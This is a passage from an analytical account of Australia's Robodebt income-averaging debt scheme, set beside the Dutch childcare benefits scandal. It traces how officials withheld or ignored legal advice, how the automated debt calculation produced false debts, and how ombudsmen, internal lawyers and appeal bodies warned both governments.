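Social Services then sought internal advice, and on 7 November its policy specialists replied that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation and could produce incorrect debts. They could not see how an official could validly decide the amount of a debt this way, or how the government could defend it in a tribunal, particularly when it had the power to ask employers for the real figures. The formal legal advice of 18 December was a more cautious, one-sentence warning that a debt derived from averaging "may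 not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

In November, a Social Services branch manager told colleagues that they would drop the idea and inform Human Services when the legal advice arrived. The advice arrived as the Christmas shutdown began, and nobody passed it on until the new year.

Human Services had never asked its own lawyers whether averaging was lawful. In a June 2014 minute, Ryman had argued that a section of the Act permitted averaging and that only departmental policy limited it to a last resort. When he requested legal advice in January 2015, he asked about online notices and about applying a result automatically if someone failed to respond, but did not raise the lawfulness of averaging. Two weeks later a colleague drafted a request that did, and he told her to hold it back because he thought the department was "very safe" on the policy advice it had.

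Ryman was right that officers already averaged income when they could not get pay records. However, the practice had been justified because an investigation had failed, and the new process left out the investigation.

### The minister's brief

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. At a meeting a week later, he asked Human Services for options to protect the integrity of welfare spending, and the department offered him the plan for the backlog. In early drafts of the plan, the department openly described averaging and acknowledged that the change would need new policy and possibly new legislation. On 20 January 2015, Social Services objected in writing that the method was inconsistent with social security law.

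Two days later, Andrew Whitecross of Social Services spoke by telephone with Mark Withnell, the Human Services general manager in charge of the proposal. Whitecross said that averaging alone could not establish an overpayment in a particular fortnight. It could at most flag possible discrepancies, and only for people who had been on benefit throughout the period covered by the tax data. He added that small discrepancies were unlikely to reflect misreporting and should not be counted in the savings estimate. By Whitecross's account, Withnell did not dispute these points, but replied that Human Services lacked the staff to collect the missing information and would not achieve the A$1.2 billion without the cases Whitecross had questioned.

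That afternoon Withnell sent his deputy secretary, Malisa Golightly, a revised description of the proposal that did not mention averaging or a need for legislation. Social Services asked for the warning about legislation to go back in. It also cautioned that the savings were at the high end of the possible range and that the department would need safeguards against "false positives", such as a minimum threshold. Human Services restored the warning but not the description of averaging.

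Morrison signed the resulting minute on 20 February 2015. It informed him that policy might have to change and that Social Services had advised that legislation would have to change too. He agreed that the departments should develop the proposal for the budget and keep working on the policy and legislative changes. The earlier inquiry concluded that he had understood the minute to involve averaging even though it did not use the word, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The New Daily (2023) reported that Morrison rejected all the findings against him and that the inquiry had accepted his evidence that his department should have advised him of the legal problems.

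### The proposal that went to Cabinet

Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, testified that around 25 February Golightly told her Morrison wanted a version that did not require legislation. Wilson replied that the government could not change how it calculated income without legislation.

On 27 February Withnell met two Social Services managers, outlined a "revised proposal" and told them it would not use averaging to calculate debts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that he had intentionally misled them. After the meeting he had Ryman delete the passage in the draft budget proposal that explained that the system would spread income equally over the period of employment. Ryman replaced it with a statement that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income or calculated overpayments, and he marked the checklist to show that no legislation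 was needed.

The rest of the plan hardly changed. It still covered 866,857 cases, and the expected gross savings fell only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan no longer used averaging.

Some Social Services staff remained suspicious. On 4 March a departmental lawyer advised that the proposal would clearly need at least some legislative amendments, and the next day a branch manager asked Human Services to say so in the document. Human Services acknowledged his email but did not add the warning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission suggests that the officers responsible may have been confident in their own view or may have misread separate advice from the Australian Government Solicitor. The Solicitor had advised that the *spending* in the proposal needed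 no new legislation, which did not settle whether the debts would be lawful.

Wilson had not seen the March legal advice. She testified that she concluded Human Services had accepted the objection because of the new wording, the checklist and an assurance she believed Golightly had given her. The false sentence thus reassured ministers who were unaware of the legal problem and a senior official who knew about it.

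The ministers who made the decision had little chance of discovering it. The proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had limited it to three pages plus the checklist. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee, which decides on spending and savings measures, worked mainly from summaries of the proposals and seldom used the documents behind them. The committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015, although the Department of Finance had not supported it.

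In the May budget the government announced the whole package, Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments, which it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that every budget proposal state whether it needs new legislation to operate lawfully, apart from any needed to authorise the spending, and that departments circulate any legal advice with the proposal. It also recommended that departments document the assumptions and data behind the expected savings and give them to the Department of Finance, which could then test them.

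### The 2015 pilots

Human Services began work on a pilot in April 2015. Staff handled the cases by hand, but if a person did not respond, staff raised a debt using the tax data, as the software would later do.

The team first asked the department's income-test specialists to approve the process. In an email of 24 April, it explained that it would spread a person's income evenly over the employment period, as officers already did when they could not get records from an employer. It added that using the method "upfront" would reduce red tape for third parties. The specialists agreed, provided that people could declare their income for each fortnight and that averaging remained the last resort. Averaging had previously followed attempts to get records from employers, but in the pilot it followed an unanswered letter.

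Only about 40 per cent of people in the pilots made contact. At that rate, averaging would decide the outcome of about 520,000 of the 866,857 cases. Some people may have ignored a letter about a genuine overpayment, but Human Services was writing to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they might no longer check, about income from as much as five years earlier. Its confidence in reviews and appeals depended on people noticing and objecting to wrong debts, and the pilots showed that most people might never respond.

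By late August the pilot team had drafted a final report that made the use of averaging clear, but Human Services does not appear to have shared it with Social Services. At a joint meeting the same week, the two departments discussed plans to automate debt calculation, recovery and appeals, and to carry out 450,000 interventions in the second year. A Human Services manager was due to explain the project to two Social Services managers, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this probably never happened.

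In November, Human Services proposed extending the scheme to two more years of data, describing the results so far as "successful compliance outcomes". The government adopted the extension in its mid-year budget update. The department released the online system to a limited group in July 2016 and to everyone that September. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the department had not properly evaluated either the pilot or the manual programme that followed it.

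### The test that nobody ran

Withnell knew that the plan relied on averaging, that Social Services considered this unlawful, and that the savings would shrink if Human Services excluded the doubtful cases. Information scattered between the two departments is therefore not an adequate explanation for the approval. The proposal that went to Cabinet included none of these facts, and it did not estimate how many people would receive a demand for money they did not owe. The pilots were not designed to produce that estimate, since counting replies to a letter does not show whether the debts of people who did not reply were correct.

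A sample audit would have shown how many averaged debts were too high, too low or entirely false. Human Services could have drawn 1,000 of the 866,857 cases at random and had experienced officers review each one in the old way, obtaining pay records from employers whether or not the recipient replied. Comparing each result with the averaged debt would have estimated each of these shares to within about three percentage points. It would also have replaced the disputed savings estimate with a measured one. The audit would have equalled about 5 per cent of a normal year's reviews, and officers already had the power to ask employers for records, so the department could have done it in 2014, before it gave any minister a savings figure.

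## How Robodebt calculated and raised debts, 2015–2019

Human Services went ahead without such an audit and ran the scheme under four successive names. Its successor, Services Australia, lists these as the PAYG Manual Intervention Process, the Online Compliance Intervention, Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income. PAYG, or "pay as you go", is the system under which Australian employers deduct tax from wages and report what they have paid. In the manual version, which began in July 2015, staff worked through about 100,000 cases. They no longer asked employers for records, and if a person did not reply, they averaged the tax figure. The Online Compliance Intervention automated that work, starting with about 1,000 people in July 2016.

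### From tax record to debt notice

Richard Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reconstructed each step of the online version in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). The Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies, and Centrelink is the name under which Human Services paid benefits.

Every year the department sent the tax office the names, birth dates and past addresses of people who had received income support. The tax office returned about six million matches, of which around 20 concerned the wrong person. Software then disregarded trivial differences, such as a missing "Pty Ltd" in a company's name, and ranked the remaining discrepancies by their size and by how long the person had been on benefit. About 300,000 a year looked like overpayments. Under the older process, an officer would then have opened the riskiest files, but the online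 system sent letters without this step.

The letter went to the person's account on myGov, the government's online portal, or to their last known address. They had 21 days to go online and "confirm" the income figures, and received a reminder if they had not done so within 14 days. The department warned that if they did not respond, it would update their record with the tax office's information. It excluded people whose files marked them as especially vulnerable, living in a remote area or needing an interpreter. But these markers came from a system for managing jobseekers, and someone who fell ill after they stopped receiving benefits might not have one.

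People who logged in saw each employer's name and the total it had reported, and could enter their pay fortnight by fortnight. The software accepted answers within set limits and passed others to a compliance officer, who could correct the entry, ask for payslips or work out the debt by hand. This was the first point at which staff might look at the case, and it came only if the person replied and the software did not accept the reply.

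The software averaged the tax figure when a person did not respond or agreed with it. If they entered their pay for only some fortnights, it spread the remainder over the blank ones. In the 2015 pilots, 40 per cent of people made contact, and half of them chose to proceed on the tax data. Together with the 60 per cent who did not make contact, this meant that roughly 80 per cent of all cases would rely on that data.

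People could easily make the mistake of agreeing with the figure. One complainant, whom Glenn calls Mr S, had worked irregular shifts as a security guard and said he had claimed benefit only when he had no work. He accepted the annual total because it was correct, and nothing on the screens had clearly told him that the department would average it or that this could be inaccurate. The software averaged the total and produced a debt of A$3,777, which fell to zero after he supplied more detail about his income.

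After the calculation, the software generated a debt notice. The notice did not explain how the department had arrived at the amount, according to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

### How averaging created false debts

The formula was a single division:

assumed income per fortnight = total reported by the employer ÷ number of fortnights in the reported period

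The software then calculated the benefit due on that assumed income, subtracted it from what the department had paid, and added up the differences. The calculation under the Social Security Act is the same, except that it uses the person's actual income in each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and receives benefit for the other 13. The employer reports A$20,800 for the year, which the system divides by 26 to get A$800 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar above A$150, that income reduces the benefit by A$325 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates a debt of A$4,225 for the 13 fortnights on benefit. The person had no income in those fortnights, so by law there was no overpayment.

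Averaging also understates this person's income during the 13 working fortnights, but that does not cancel the error, because they received no benefit then. The department attributed half of their wages to a period when they earned nothing and raised a debt against them on that basis.

The result depended heavily on the employment dates. If the employer had reported that the job lasted 13 fortnights, the average would have been A$1,600 a fortnight, all of it outside the period on benefit, and no debt would have appeared. But employers had to give the tax office only an annual total. According to *Data matching*, a Senate committee chapter published by the Parliament of Australia, 49.1 per cent of the income records that the tax office transferred in 2016 covered a full year of employment. This figure shows how many calculations relied on a period that nobody had checked, but it is not an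 error rate, because some of those people really had worked all year.

Even accurate start and end dates could mislead. Glenn gives the example of a student who works for two weeks in each holiday and whose employer reports one continuous job. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, describes a further problem for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so somebody who finishes a course in December and starts a full-time job in January does both in the same tax year.

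Averaging could also produce a debt that was too small. Under the same simplified test, a person who stays on benefit all year, alternates between earning nothing one fortnight and A$1,200 the next, and declares none of it is overpaid by A$6,825. Averaging assumes A$600 in every fortnight and produces a debt of only A$5,850, because it applies the A$150 allowance 26 times instead of 13. The department did not know how often its debts were too high or too low, and when Glenn asked whether it had modelled how many were likely to be, it told him that it had not.

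### The penalty and the debt collectors

The software could add a 10 per cent penalty, which the department called a recovery fee. The law allows this fee when someone fails to provide information without a reasonable excuse. The online system added it whenever a person had not made contact or had answered that no personal factors had affected their ability to declare their income. In the example above, the fee would raise the false debt from A$4,225 to A$4,647.50.

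In early June 2016, an Ombudsman investigator questioned this plan, pointing out that under existing practice the department could charge the fee only after contacting the person. On 30 June, a Human Services lawyer advised that charging it automatically when someone had not responded online would not satisfy the reasonable-excuse provision, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The online system started the next day with the automatic fee in place. A person who had moved house and never received the letter would always meet the software's test for the fee, despite having an obvious excuse and no opportunity to give it.

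People still on benefit had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department automatically began withholding up to 15 per cent of each payment, according to the Royal Commission's report, quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Former recipients had to agree to a repayment plan. If they did not, the department could send the debt to a collection agency or seize their tax refund. It could also take money from wages and bank accounts, add interest and stop a debtor from leaving the country. The department produced the vast majority of its orders to the tax office and banks automatically.

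A debt could pass from the tax match to a collection agency without any employee examining it. A woman whom Glenn calls Ms G had set up a myGov account only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In October 2016 she found letters there about her income in 2010–11 and a debt of A$2,914. She was about to give birth, and after the birth her baby was ill in hospital. In mid-November she emailed the department to ask for an explanation, and an officer tried to contact her once. On 2 December the system referred her debt to a collection agency because she had not arranged to pay. When she later supplied payslips, an officer recalculated the debt as A$610.

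### Who had to prove what

The calculation was old, as the department often pointed out, but the scheme changed who had to find the evidence. According to *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues on the Ombudsman's staff, the task of collecting and entering past pay shifted almost entirely to the recipient.

Meers and colleagues compare the scheme with two other government systems in which people enter their own figures, the fortnightly income report for benefit recipients and the online tax return. Both cover recent income, and their users generally know to keep their papers and are mostly still in contact with the agency. Robodebt covered income from up to six years earlier, often for people who had stopped receiving benefits and had no reason to update their address.

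At least when the scheme began, the department's website told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed or would not help, and some recipients were embarrassed to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits. But the department still had the legal power to obtain records from employers and banks.

Recipients of the letters were not legally required to reply. The letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us", but the department had not issued them as formal notices under the provisions that allow it to demand information. A person who ignored one could still end up with a debt and a penalty.

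The department defended this approach as using the best information it had. But its internal guidelines told staff to attempt "every possible means" to find the actual income first, and warned that averaging over 12 months gives a wrong result for people who worked only part of the year. In June 2016, staff circulated this passage under the heading of legal and policy advice for the online system. The National Anti-Corruption Commission suggests that they may have thought giving the recipient every opportunity to reply amounted to trying every possible means. The two were not equivalent, because staff could still have written to the employer.

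Glenn was more lenient about accuracy. He was satisfied that the debts raised by the Department of Human Services (DHS) were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". By that test, however, an agency can make its decisions more defensible by collecting less information. Glenn himself considered it unreasonable and unfair to expect people to produce evidence that was several years old or that they could not get, and he recommended that the department use its powers when they had genuinely tried and failed.

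The department also made it hard to ask for help. It did not add the compliance team's telephone number to the first letter until 20 January 2017, after the Ombudsman's office recommended doing so. The number was already on the debt notice, but the department sent that only after raising the debt. People rang the general Centrelink lines instead, waited a long time and reached staff who often did not know how the system worked. Managers had told compliance officers to direct callers back online. When the department redesigned the letter in February 2017, it moved the number from bold type on the first page to ordinary type on the back.

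### Faults in the software

Scott Britton, a Human Services official who worked on the online system, told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the department had developed it far too hastily. The software was behind schedule, and the planners had paid too little attention to the many people who could not deal with the department online. Britton resisted pressure from Golightly, the deputy secretary, to launch the system. He went on leave in September 2016, and the department launched it while he was away.

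Some of the faults produced debts by themselves. If a person had declared wages from "Maccas" and the tax record named the company differently, the software could treat them as two employers and count the income twice. Under the simplified test, someone who correctly declared A$400 a fortnight should lose A$125 of benefit. If the software counted A$800, it would deduct A$325, and over a full year on benefit the false debt would be A$5,200. This could happen even to someone with steady earnings, for whom averaging was harmless.

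The software also sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it treated some allowances wrongly. According to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, nobody had tested the response screens with users, people had trouble uploading documents, and the platform occasionally went down. Compliance officers struggled with the platform too. In two of Glenn's cases, an officer wrongly marked a review as complete, so the person received a letter indicating that they owed nothing or had nothing more to do at about the same time as a collection agency demanded the full amount.

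### Scale and accuracy

At its peak, the online system sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases officers had previously reviewed in a year. Human Services expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. By 27 January 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the online system, which was close to the share the pilots had implied.

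About a fifth of the people who received a letter turned out to have no debt, so critics and the press said that 20 per cent of the letters were mistakes. Glenn rejected this description because a letter asking someone to explain a discrepancy is not yet an accusation, and because between 17 and 26 per cent of discrepancies had also come to nothing in the older manual process. He is right that the figure is not an error rate. But the similar figures are not reassuring, because officers had already taken the riskiest cases and the remaining ones should have included more people who owed nothing, as Glenn acknowledges elsewhere in his report. If the share of cleared cases did not rise, one likely explanation is that many people who owed nothing failed to prove it.

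The pilot results had also been falsely reassuring. Almost 70 per cent of the cases ended in a debt, averaging A$2,546, and only about 2 per cent of people appealed. But reviewers changed the debt in seven of the first eight appeals they decided, reducing or otherwise varying five debts and setting two aside. Most of the changes were slight, and eight cases are too few to generalise from, but these were the only pilot debts that reviewers had examined at a recipient's request.

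Glenn's report includes six complaints in which it is possible to compare the original debt with the amount left after a reassessment.

| Complainant | How the debt arose | First debt | After reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms B | Letters went to her parents' address | A$1,442 | A$268 |
| Ms C | Casual work for several employers | A$4,386 | A$508 |
| Ms D | Accepted the tax figures online | A$2,203 | A$332 |
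| Ms G | Letters went to an online account she used for Medicare | A$2,914 | A$610 |
| Ms H | Employer's record covered a full year, but she had left in November | A$5,875 | A$0 |
| Mr S | Accepted the tax figures online | A$3,777 | A$0 |

The six debts fell from about A$20,600 to A$1,700 in total. These people had complained and found evidence, so their cases show how large the errors could be but not how common they were. Glenn suggested that the department audit a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had never replied.

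### The return of staff

The online system did not save as much labour as the department had expected. So many people called and visited that the department had to bring in large numbers of short-term and agency workers. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says these workers lacked the necessary expertise. It also reports evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements.

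From February 2017 the department redesigned the process, which became Employment Income Confirmation. It sent the first letters by registered post and telephoned people who had not responded. People now had 28 days from the day the letter arrived to respond, no longer needed a myGov account, and could enter amounts from bank statements. An officer took over if someone disputed any part of the assessment, had a complicated income or could not find their records. The department also promised to pause collection during an internal review, and it stopped automatically adding the penalty when a person had not made contact.

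| Version | Who had to find the fortnightly pay | If the person did not reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Recipient, then an officer asked the employer | Officer asked the employer and averaged only as a last resort |
| Manual process, from July 2015 | Recipient | Officer averaged the tax figure |
| Online system, from July 2016 | Recipient | Software averaged the tax figure |
| Redesigned system, from February 2017 | Recipient, with an officer's help in disputed or complicated cases | Department tried to telephone, then averaged the tax figure |

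Whether this amounted to case review depended on what evidence the recipient could provide. Ms D received a case review after she handed in payslips at a Centrelink office. A specialist recalculated her debt from her actual earnings, and it fell by 85 per cent.

When she first claimed benefit, years before the letter arrived, Ms H told Centrelink that she had left her job. She uploaded an employment contract and bank statements, but an officer decided that she had worked all year, which the department later accepted was a mistake. Another officer told her that nothing could be done without payslips and a separation certificate from a business that had since changed hands several times. Employees had opened her file twice without checking what the department already knew. In January 2017, a long-serving Centrelink worker alleged in Self Employed Australia that officers were instructed not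 to check automated results against evidence that the person or employer had previously supplied. The department introduced a manual check in response to such problems.

When people did not reply, staff made little difference to the calculation. A telephone call might persuade someone to send in payslips, but if it failed, the department still divided the tax figure by the number of fortnights. The 2017 version of its data-matching protocol no longer mentioned contacting employers, and the redesigned letters included a debt notice for people it had not been in contact with. Australian officers could reduce a debt to zero, but usually only if the recipient supplied the evidence, whereas Dutch officials had the files but could not reduce the debt. Every version of the scheme allowed averaged tax data to establish a debt until November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts on that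 basis alone.

### How many people and how much money

The Federal Court's figures are the most precise totals for the whole scheme. The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The averages were about A$4,070 for each person with a debt and A$1,970 for each person who paid. About 52,000 people paid nothing.

Other official totals differ slightly. A Senate committee's 2022 report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the debts totalled A$1.73 billion and that the government pursued almost A$752 million from 381,000 people. The Royal Commission's overview gives A$746 million in refunds and A$1.751 billion in debts written off. The gaps probably reflect different dates and the difference between money collected and money refunded. The A$1.751 billion almost certainly includes the debts that people had already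 paid, so adding the refunds to it, for a total of about A$2.5 billion, would count that money twice.

The lower figures from the scheme's early period cover only part of it. Glenn reports that 126,571 people received debt notices from the online system in 2016, about 8 per cent of the 1.57 million people the department sent any kind of debt notice that year. That figure excludes the manual version and everything after December 2016. The figure of 99,404 people with averaged debts implies a total of about 131,000 people in the online system by late January 2017, far fewer than the number of letters sent at up to 20,000 a week. That total therefore probably covers only completed cases and leaves out people who were still searching for payslips or had not yet seen the letter.

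## The warnings both governments received and the rulings of 2019

Human Services kept averaging income until November 2019, and the Dutch Benefits Office kept reclaiming whole benefits until late that year. By then the public, government staff, ombudsmen, lawyers and appeal bodies had been warning both governments for years. Many of these warnings reached someone who could have changed the rule or pressed for a change.

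### Complaints and press reports

In Australia, the media had named the online system "Robodebt" by December 2016, three months after Human Services opened it to everyone. Public criticism was constant, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman saw a spike in complaints about Centrelink debts. *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* (O'Brien and Chen, 2024) lists some of what the Royal Commission heard about this period, including debt notices that reached struggling families at Christmas and an account of a young man's suicide.

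According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department paused the online system in January 2017 while it worked on the problems recipients had with it, and hired the consultancy PwC to help with operational issues. In public, ministers and agencies chose, in the Royal Commission's later words, to "double down". A Senate committee reported in June that many recipients felt too overwhelmed to challenge a debt. The department took the complaints as evidence of bad letters and a bad website, which was partly right. Few complainants could point to the deeper fault, because the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount.

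Dutch complaints began earlier and went straight to ministers. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister of social affairs, read in early 2013 that the De Appelbloesem parents had to repay large sums, and he received letters from and on behalf of those parents in December 2013 and June 2014. That September he cited the high repayments in parliament to argue for direct funding, a new system meant to replace the benefit. When a member of parliament asked what he would do for parents already in debt, he referred her to the state secretary for finance.

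By September 2016 the government knew that 20,000 parents had childcare debts they could not pay off in the normal way. Asscher later testified to the Dutch House of Representatives that these parents would not have benefited from the new system. The government abandoned the system in April 2018, after almost four years of working on a future remedy instead of helping the people who had complained.

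### Objections from staff

Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, had reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing. Other public servants told the Royal Commission anonymously that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service.

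In the Netherlands, staff objections went much higher before they stalled, according to the inquiry's reconstruction. In the summer of 2014, employees told the Benefits Office's management team that the office was demanding very large repayments from parents who had left only part of their contribution unpaid. On 2 September the team decided that staff could set the benefit proportionately in such cases. In November Peter Veld, the head of the tax administration, sent a memo about the clients of De Parel, a childcare organisation, to Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers as state secretary. Describing himself as less of an insider, Wiebes wrote in the margin that he wondered why parents had to repay everything and not just the contribution. His officials then proposed changing the law to base the benefit on the costs a parent had actually paid, except in cases of fraud. Wiebes agreed to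 telephone Asscher if the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment refused.

Officials at the ministry had meant to put the proposal in Asscher's papers for the Christmas recess but left it out, and on 30 January 2015 their childcare director said that the ministry would not propose an amendment. Veld knew this within days. Nobody told Wiebes, so he never made the call, and Asscher testified that no such proposal ever reached him. In July Asscher was informed in an official paper that the matter was no longer a priority for Wiebes, but Veld could not imagine where that had come from.

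Wiebes tried once more in January 2016. He noted that reclaiming only the contribution seemed reasonable to him even if it was not in line with the law, and he called in the team handling De Parel. They spoke of the parents with such venom that he left the meeting convinced of the parents' bad faith. He had probably also seen a presentation showing that 87 per cent of the De Parel parents had no right to the benefit after the office had assessed their objections. The office had assessed those objections under the all-or-nothing rule, which also denied the benefit to a parent who had paid 98 per cent of the bill, so the figure could not show whether the rule was too harsh. Parliament then voted down a motion to reclaim only the contributions from De Parel's victims.

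### The two ombudsmen

Both countries' ombudsmen reported in 2017, Richard Glenn in Australia in April and the Dutch National Ombudsman in August. Each found serious faults in how the agency had treated people, but neither told it to abandon the rule that produced the debts.

Glenn criticised the online system's fairness, usability and transparency, but accepted its debts as accurate on the information the department held. Meers and colleagues, who worked on the investigation, explain that an agency can decide again when it gets more information, so the investigators reasoned that the system would calculate an accurate debt if the person was ready, willing and able to collect and enter their past pay. They concluded that everything depended on how well people could use the system, so they concentrated on the letters, the screens and the help available. They found that even well-educated users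 had struggled.

The argument fails for the people who never replied, because better screens could not help someone who had not received the letter. The department had only an annual total for these people, and the question was whether such a total could prove a debt at all. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled Glenn's office when it asked about the legal basis.

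The department accepted the recommendations and improved its letters, and the online system resumed, apparently cleared of fault. The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system* reported the findings under the heading "System vindicated. Implementation, not so much".

The Dutch investigation began with Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for parents in CAF 11, the group of families who had lost their benefit because the office suspected their childminding agency. She had first been sent to the tax administration's own complaints department, without success. The Ombudsman started work in November 2016, and in August 2017 he published a report on 232 families under a title that means "No power play, but fair play". He found that the Benefits Office had put them in an impossible position, had not played fair when it stopped their payments, and had shown no urgency about their objections. He recommended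 that the office follow the legal procedure in future, tell parents which document was missing, apologise and pay compensation, and reassess the objections it had rejected.

Officials presented this to ministers as one bad case and said the office had stopped cutting off whole groups in 2016. Wiebes thought the proposed response was too much of a one-sided "mea culpa". In September he told parliament there was no evidence that the sudden stops and repayment demands had caused parents unnecessary harm, an answer he later called idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, followed advice to apologise only to parents who turned out to have been entitled to the benefit and to let individuals apply for damages. Entitlement still depended on the all-or-nothing rule, so the apology could exclude a parent with a small gap in the paperwork.

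Wiebes, Snel and the new head of the tax administration all testified that they had thought the CAF 11 case was isolated, and none of them asked how many others there were. In August 2019 Snel learned that the same team's other cases had affected 8,405 parents, about 36 times as many as the Ombudsman had studied.

### Lawyers inside the agencies

While the Ombudsman investigated, the Benefits Office's managers asked their new technical coordinator, Sandra Palmen, to examine CAF 11 as well. In a memo she sent them on 13 March 2017, she concluded that the office had acted reprehensibly. It had stopped the benefits of some 300 people for an invalid reason, left objections unanswered for two years and worked without instructions for such cases. She advised the managers to uphold the lawyer's complaint, offer compensation, perhaps through a settlement, and review the office's procedures.

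The management team considered the memo the next day but discussed only how to proceed, according to Gerard Blankestijn, then the office's director. It decided that staff should look at each parent individually again. When González Pérez came to discuss a solution that spring, the office asked her for more documents, and she eventually broke off the talks.

Blankestijn said the memo should have been filed with the minutes, but nobody filed it. He did not mention it when his office briefed Wiebes and Snel on the Ombudsman's report, because he thought the Ombudsman had covered the same points. In June 2019 an official passed it on to colleagues who were preparing Snel for a debate. They used it in one of their first factsheets, which Snel discussed briefly, but it was missing from the next set. The inquiry could not establish who had left it out. Parliament received the memo in October 2020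 without its most important passages, and in full only that December.

Australian officials also had an early legal warning in the 2014 advice that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. In 2018 the head of Human Services raised concerns about lawfulness with the department's chief counsel. In September 2019, more than four years after the first pilots, the Solicitor-General, who gives the government its most authoritative legal opinions, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. This advice, which came from outside the two departments, ended the scheme.

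The Royal Commission recommended that departments either finalise draft legal advice or document their reasons for not doing so within three months, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. This would make it harder to leave unwelcome advice in draft. It would not have helped with Palmen's memo, which was finished, blunt and delivered to the right people within a day. Her managers had no duty to answer it or to show it to anyone above them.

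### Appeal bodies

Australians could take a Centrelink debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members reviewed the case from the beginning and could replace the department's decision. Members began to question averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the averaged debts were unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* counts 431 decisions in which members were not satisfied with an averaged debt and 114 in which they accepted one.

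The department could challenge a decision like Carney's by asking for a second review in the tribunal's General Division, and from there appeal to the Federal Court on a question of law. If it accepted the decision, it had to stop averaging. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government elected in 2022, complained in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that his predecessors had done neither and had pretended the decisions were not happening. The tribunal did not publish its first-instance decisions on social security, so other recipients and their lawyers could not cite them. Carney told ABC News (2023) that if the department had appealed and lost, the decisions would have become public and could have halted the scheme. In September 2017, the month of his fifth decision, Cabinet rejected the renewal of his term. This surprised him, but the timing alone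 does not show why Cabinet did it.

If the department had acted on Carney's decisions, it could have spared most of the people who later faced unlawful debts. Carney also said that perhaps only a few hundred people would then have faced such debts, but that cannot be right, because Human Services had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people before he decided his first case.

The head of the department's appeals branch had never read the key ruling, according to The New Daily's report on the inquiry's hearings, *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. The staff had other work, but somebody could have sorted the department's losses by reason. At least one colleague saw what was at stake, writing in an email that letting a "zero-debt" decision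 stand without an appeal would open "Pandora's box", according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023).

On the same day as Carney's first decision, 8 March 2017, the Dutch Council of State ruled in favour of a parent in CAF 11. The office had stopped her payments partway through 2014 without following the rules, so she only had to prove her childcare payments up to that point. The court stressed that this was an exception for unlawful stops and had nothing to do with proportionality.

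Otherwise it had ruled against claimants for years. In July 2011 it held that a childminding contract that omitted the hourly rate, the number of hours or the duration did not count as a contract, so the parent had no right to the benefit. In August 2011, in a housing benefit case, it held that the office could neither waive nor reduce a repayment. In 2013 it rejected a mother's argument that repaying would cause her serious hardship. In 2014 it held that reclaiming an advance did not deprive parents of their property, because the advance had never been theirs. In June 2016 it set out the whole doctrine in detail and concluded that the office could not take into account costs a parent could prove they had paid.

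The office's evidence in that last case is hard to reconcile with its records. It told the judges that the law did not allow proportionality, and that even a threshold, such as accepting parents who had paid 95 per cent, would be arbitrary and might tempt people to underpay. But its management team had decided in September 2014 that staff could set benefits proportionately, and had confirmed this in February 2015. The inquiry could not find out what happened to that decision.

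The Benefits Office sought court rulings on its strict reading of the law, won them and then treated itself as bound, whereas Human Services kept losing in the tribunal and avoided the court that could have bound it. The Council of State's rulings were published online, but this helped the Dutch parents less than one might hope. Professor Zijlstra, who searched the legal literature for the inquiry, found only two authors who had written about the all-or-nothing case law before October 2019. Both were scathing about it, one in 2018 and the other in May 2019.

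### What managers counted

The progress reports that Dutch ministers received consisted of large totals, targets and performance indicators. A comparison of what the office reclaimed with what the parent had failed to pay would have been more useful. During the hearings, one member of the inquiry said the office had in some cases reclaimed up to 25 times the parent's contribution. The office had both amounts on file, and no court ruling prevented it from reporting the ratio to a minister.

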